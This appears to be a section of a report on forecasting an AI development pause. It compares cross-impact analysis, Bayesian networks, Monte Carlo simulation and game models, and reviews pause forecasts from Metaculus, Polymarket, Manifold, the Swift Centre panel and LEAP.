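| **Game with a pause as an outcome** | Each side's payoffs and beliefs | How incentives lead to a pause | Which equilibrium the players reach |

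Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in the 1960s for panels of experts. Its main practical benefit here is exposing inconsistent estimates. If fast and slow races are equally likely, and a panel gives a pause a 40 percent chance in a fast race and 30 percent in a slow one, the overall chance of a pause must be 35 percent. If the panel has also put that overall chance at 30 percent, it must change at least one of its estimates. It also follows from the first three estimates that 57 percent of pauses happen in fast races, which the panel can check against its own judgement.

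The example about US-China relations is a small Bayesian network with three events, and it needs five probabilities. If race speed also affected pauses directly, it would need seven. These networks don't allow loops, so a modeller can't draw one arrow from the race to the pause and another back. The usual solution is to copy the network for each month or year, so that the race in one year affects the chance of a pause in the next, and that pause affects the race after it. This is closer to how events unfold, but the modeller has to guess many more probabilities.

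A Monte Carlo simulation, such as the AI Futures Project uses, runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs. If fast races and pauses tend to occur together, the modeller draws them jointly. But a single correlation can miss much of the relationship between them. Suppose that slow, medium and fast races are equally likely, and that the chances of a pause are 10, 70 and 10 percent respectively. The correlation between speed and pausing is then zero. If a pause removes 10, 40 and 10 points of risk respectively, assuming independence overstates the total risk by 4 points, because most pauses happen in medium-speed races, where they reduce risk the most.

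Researchers can also find correlations in a simulation by keeping only the runs that match some condition. Lifland and colleagues did this with the AI Futures Model after METR's report on progress at Anthropic. They kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In those runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later, because AI's contribution usually grew more slowly in the runs that met both conditions.

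Filtering in this way could show how often fast races include a pause only if the simulation produced pauses itself, but in the AI Futures Model the user supplies them. Filtering also relies on runs that were unlikely under the model. Even in its most aggressive version, the probability of a speed-up of that size by November had been less than 4 percent.

Game models can explain why a pause happens, but they usually give only a range for its probability. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with two evenly matched states, a joint pause is stable when the harm of a catastrophe is above about 1.6, and it is the only stable outcome above about 8.9. If a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that the harm is below 1.6, a 50 percent chance that it is between the two thresholds, and a 10 percent chance that it is higher, the chance of a joint pause is between 10 and 60 percent. The exact figure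 depends on how often the states coordinate on a pause when the harm is between the thresholds. Gan's agreement game also gives only a range, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium even with good inspections.

For a forecast with a deadline, competing hazards are probably the best starting point. They need few numbers, and the forecaster has to compare how much a faster race speeds up politics with how much it speeds up AI. A game or a Bayesian network could then help justify the hazards. Adding detail before estimating those two effects would mostly make the guesswork harder to see.

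### Published forecasts of a pause

Before 2026, forecasters thought a pause was very unlikely. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, 28 people estimated the chance that a developer would pause the training of a language model because of a dangerous capability. They put it at 3 percent if a model passed a test of autonomous replication (roughly, surviving and copying itself without help) before 2025, and at 1 percent if none did. No model passed, so Metaculus cancelled the 3 percent forecast and could score only the 1 percent forecast. Both forecasts were conditional on what AI can do, which is related to how fast developers are racing but not the same thing.

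Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) asked whether any of the three companies would announce before 2026 that it was halting all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. The 85 forecasters gave this a 2.5 percent chance.

By October 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket saw a 40 percent chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Anthropic announced its six-week pretraining delay a month after that deadline. The contrast with 2.5 percent suggests how much opinion had moved, but the two questions differ and neither is about a joint pause.

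Manifold's market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* gives a 23 percent chance of an international pause by the end of 2033. The agreement would need serious enforcement, so voluntary guidelines wouldn't count. The market uses play money and has had little trading, so the figure is weak evidence.

In the most useful recent forecast, the Swift Centre panel gives a 19 percent chance that deliberate pacing of any kind delays TED-AI by at least a year. This includes voluntary slowdowns and government rules as well as outright pauses. A one-month delay is much easier to achieve, and some forecasters thought existing safety measures might already have caused one.

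The panel disagreed most about long delays. Forecasters put the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year delay at anywhere from 17 to 80 percent, largely because they disagreed about how soon China would catch up and how likely a deal with China was. They thought an industry-wide slowdown might need government action, which would be more likely after a catastrophe caused by AI. American states seemed more likely than the federal government to attempt pacing but less able to cause a long delay. Federal action would need the support of the president or two thirds of both houses of Congress.

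The panel's answers are also weak evidence about the correlation. Four forecasters gave a 25 to 30 percent chance that government-mandated pacing would delay TED-AI by at least a month, and four gave 55 to 70 percent. The lower group tended to expect AI soonest. This fits the view that a fast race leaves governments too little time, but the comparison is between different people, who may disagree about politics for reasons unrelated to AI's speed. Measuring the correlation would require each forecaster to estimate the chance of pacing twice, once for a fast race and once for a slow one.

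The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) came close to doing this in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about risk under slow and rapid progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly.

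LEAP also asked whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. These figures aren't broken down by the speed of progress. A company that can't release a model may also still use it to build the next one. The question excludes restrictions on models that are already public, so it didn't count the US government's suspension in June of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

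Simply combining these two sets of answers would count some restraint twice. Some of LEAP's forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Their risk estimates for rapid progress therefore already include some restraint, and subtracting the benefit of a pause would count it again. LEAP could avoid this by asking for the chance of a pause under both slow and rapid progress, and then for the risk with and without a pause in each case. The covariance rule requires only those six answers and the chance of rapid progress.
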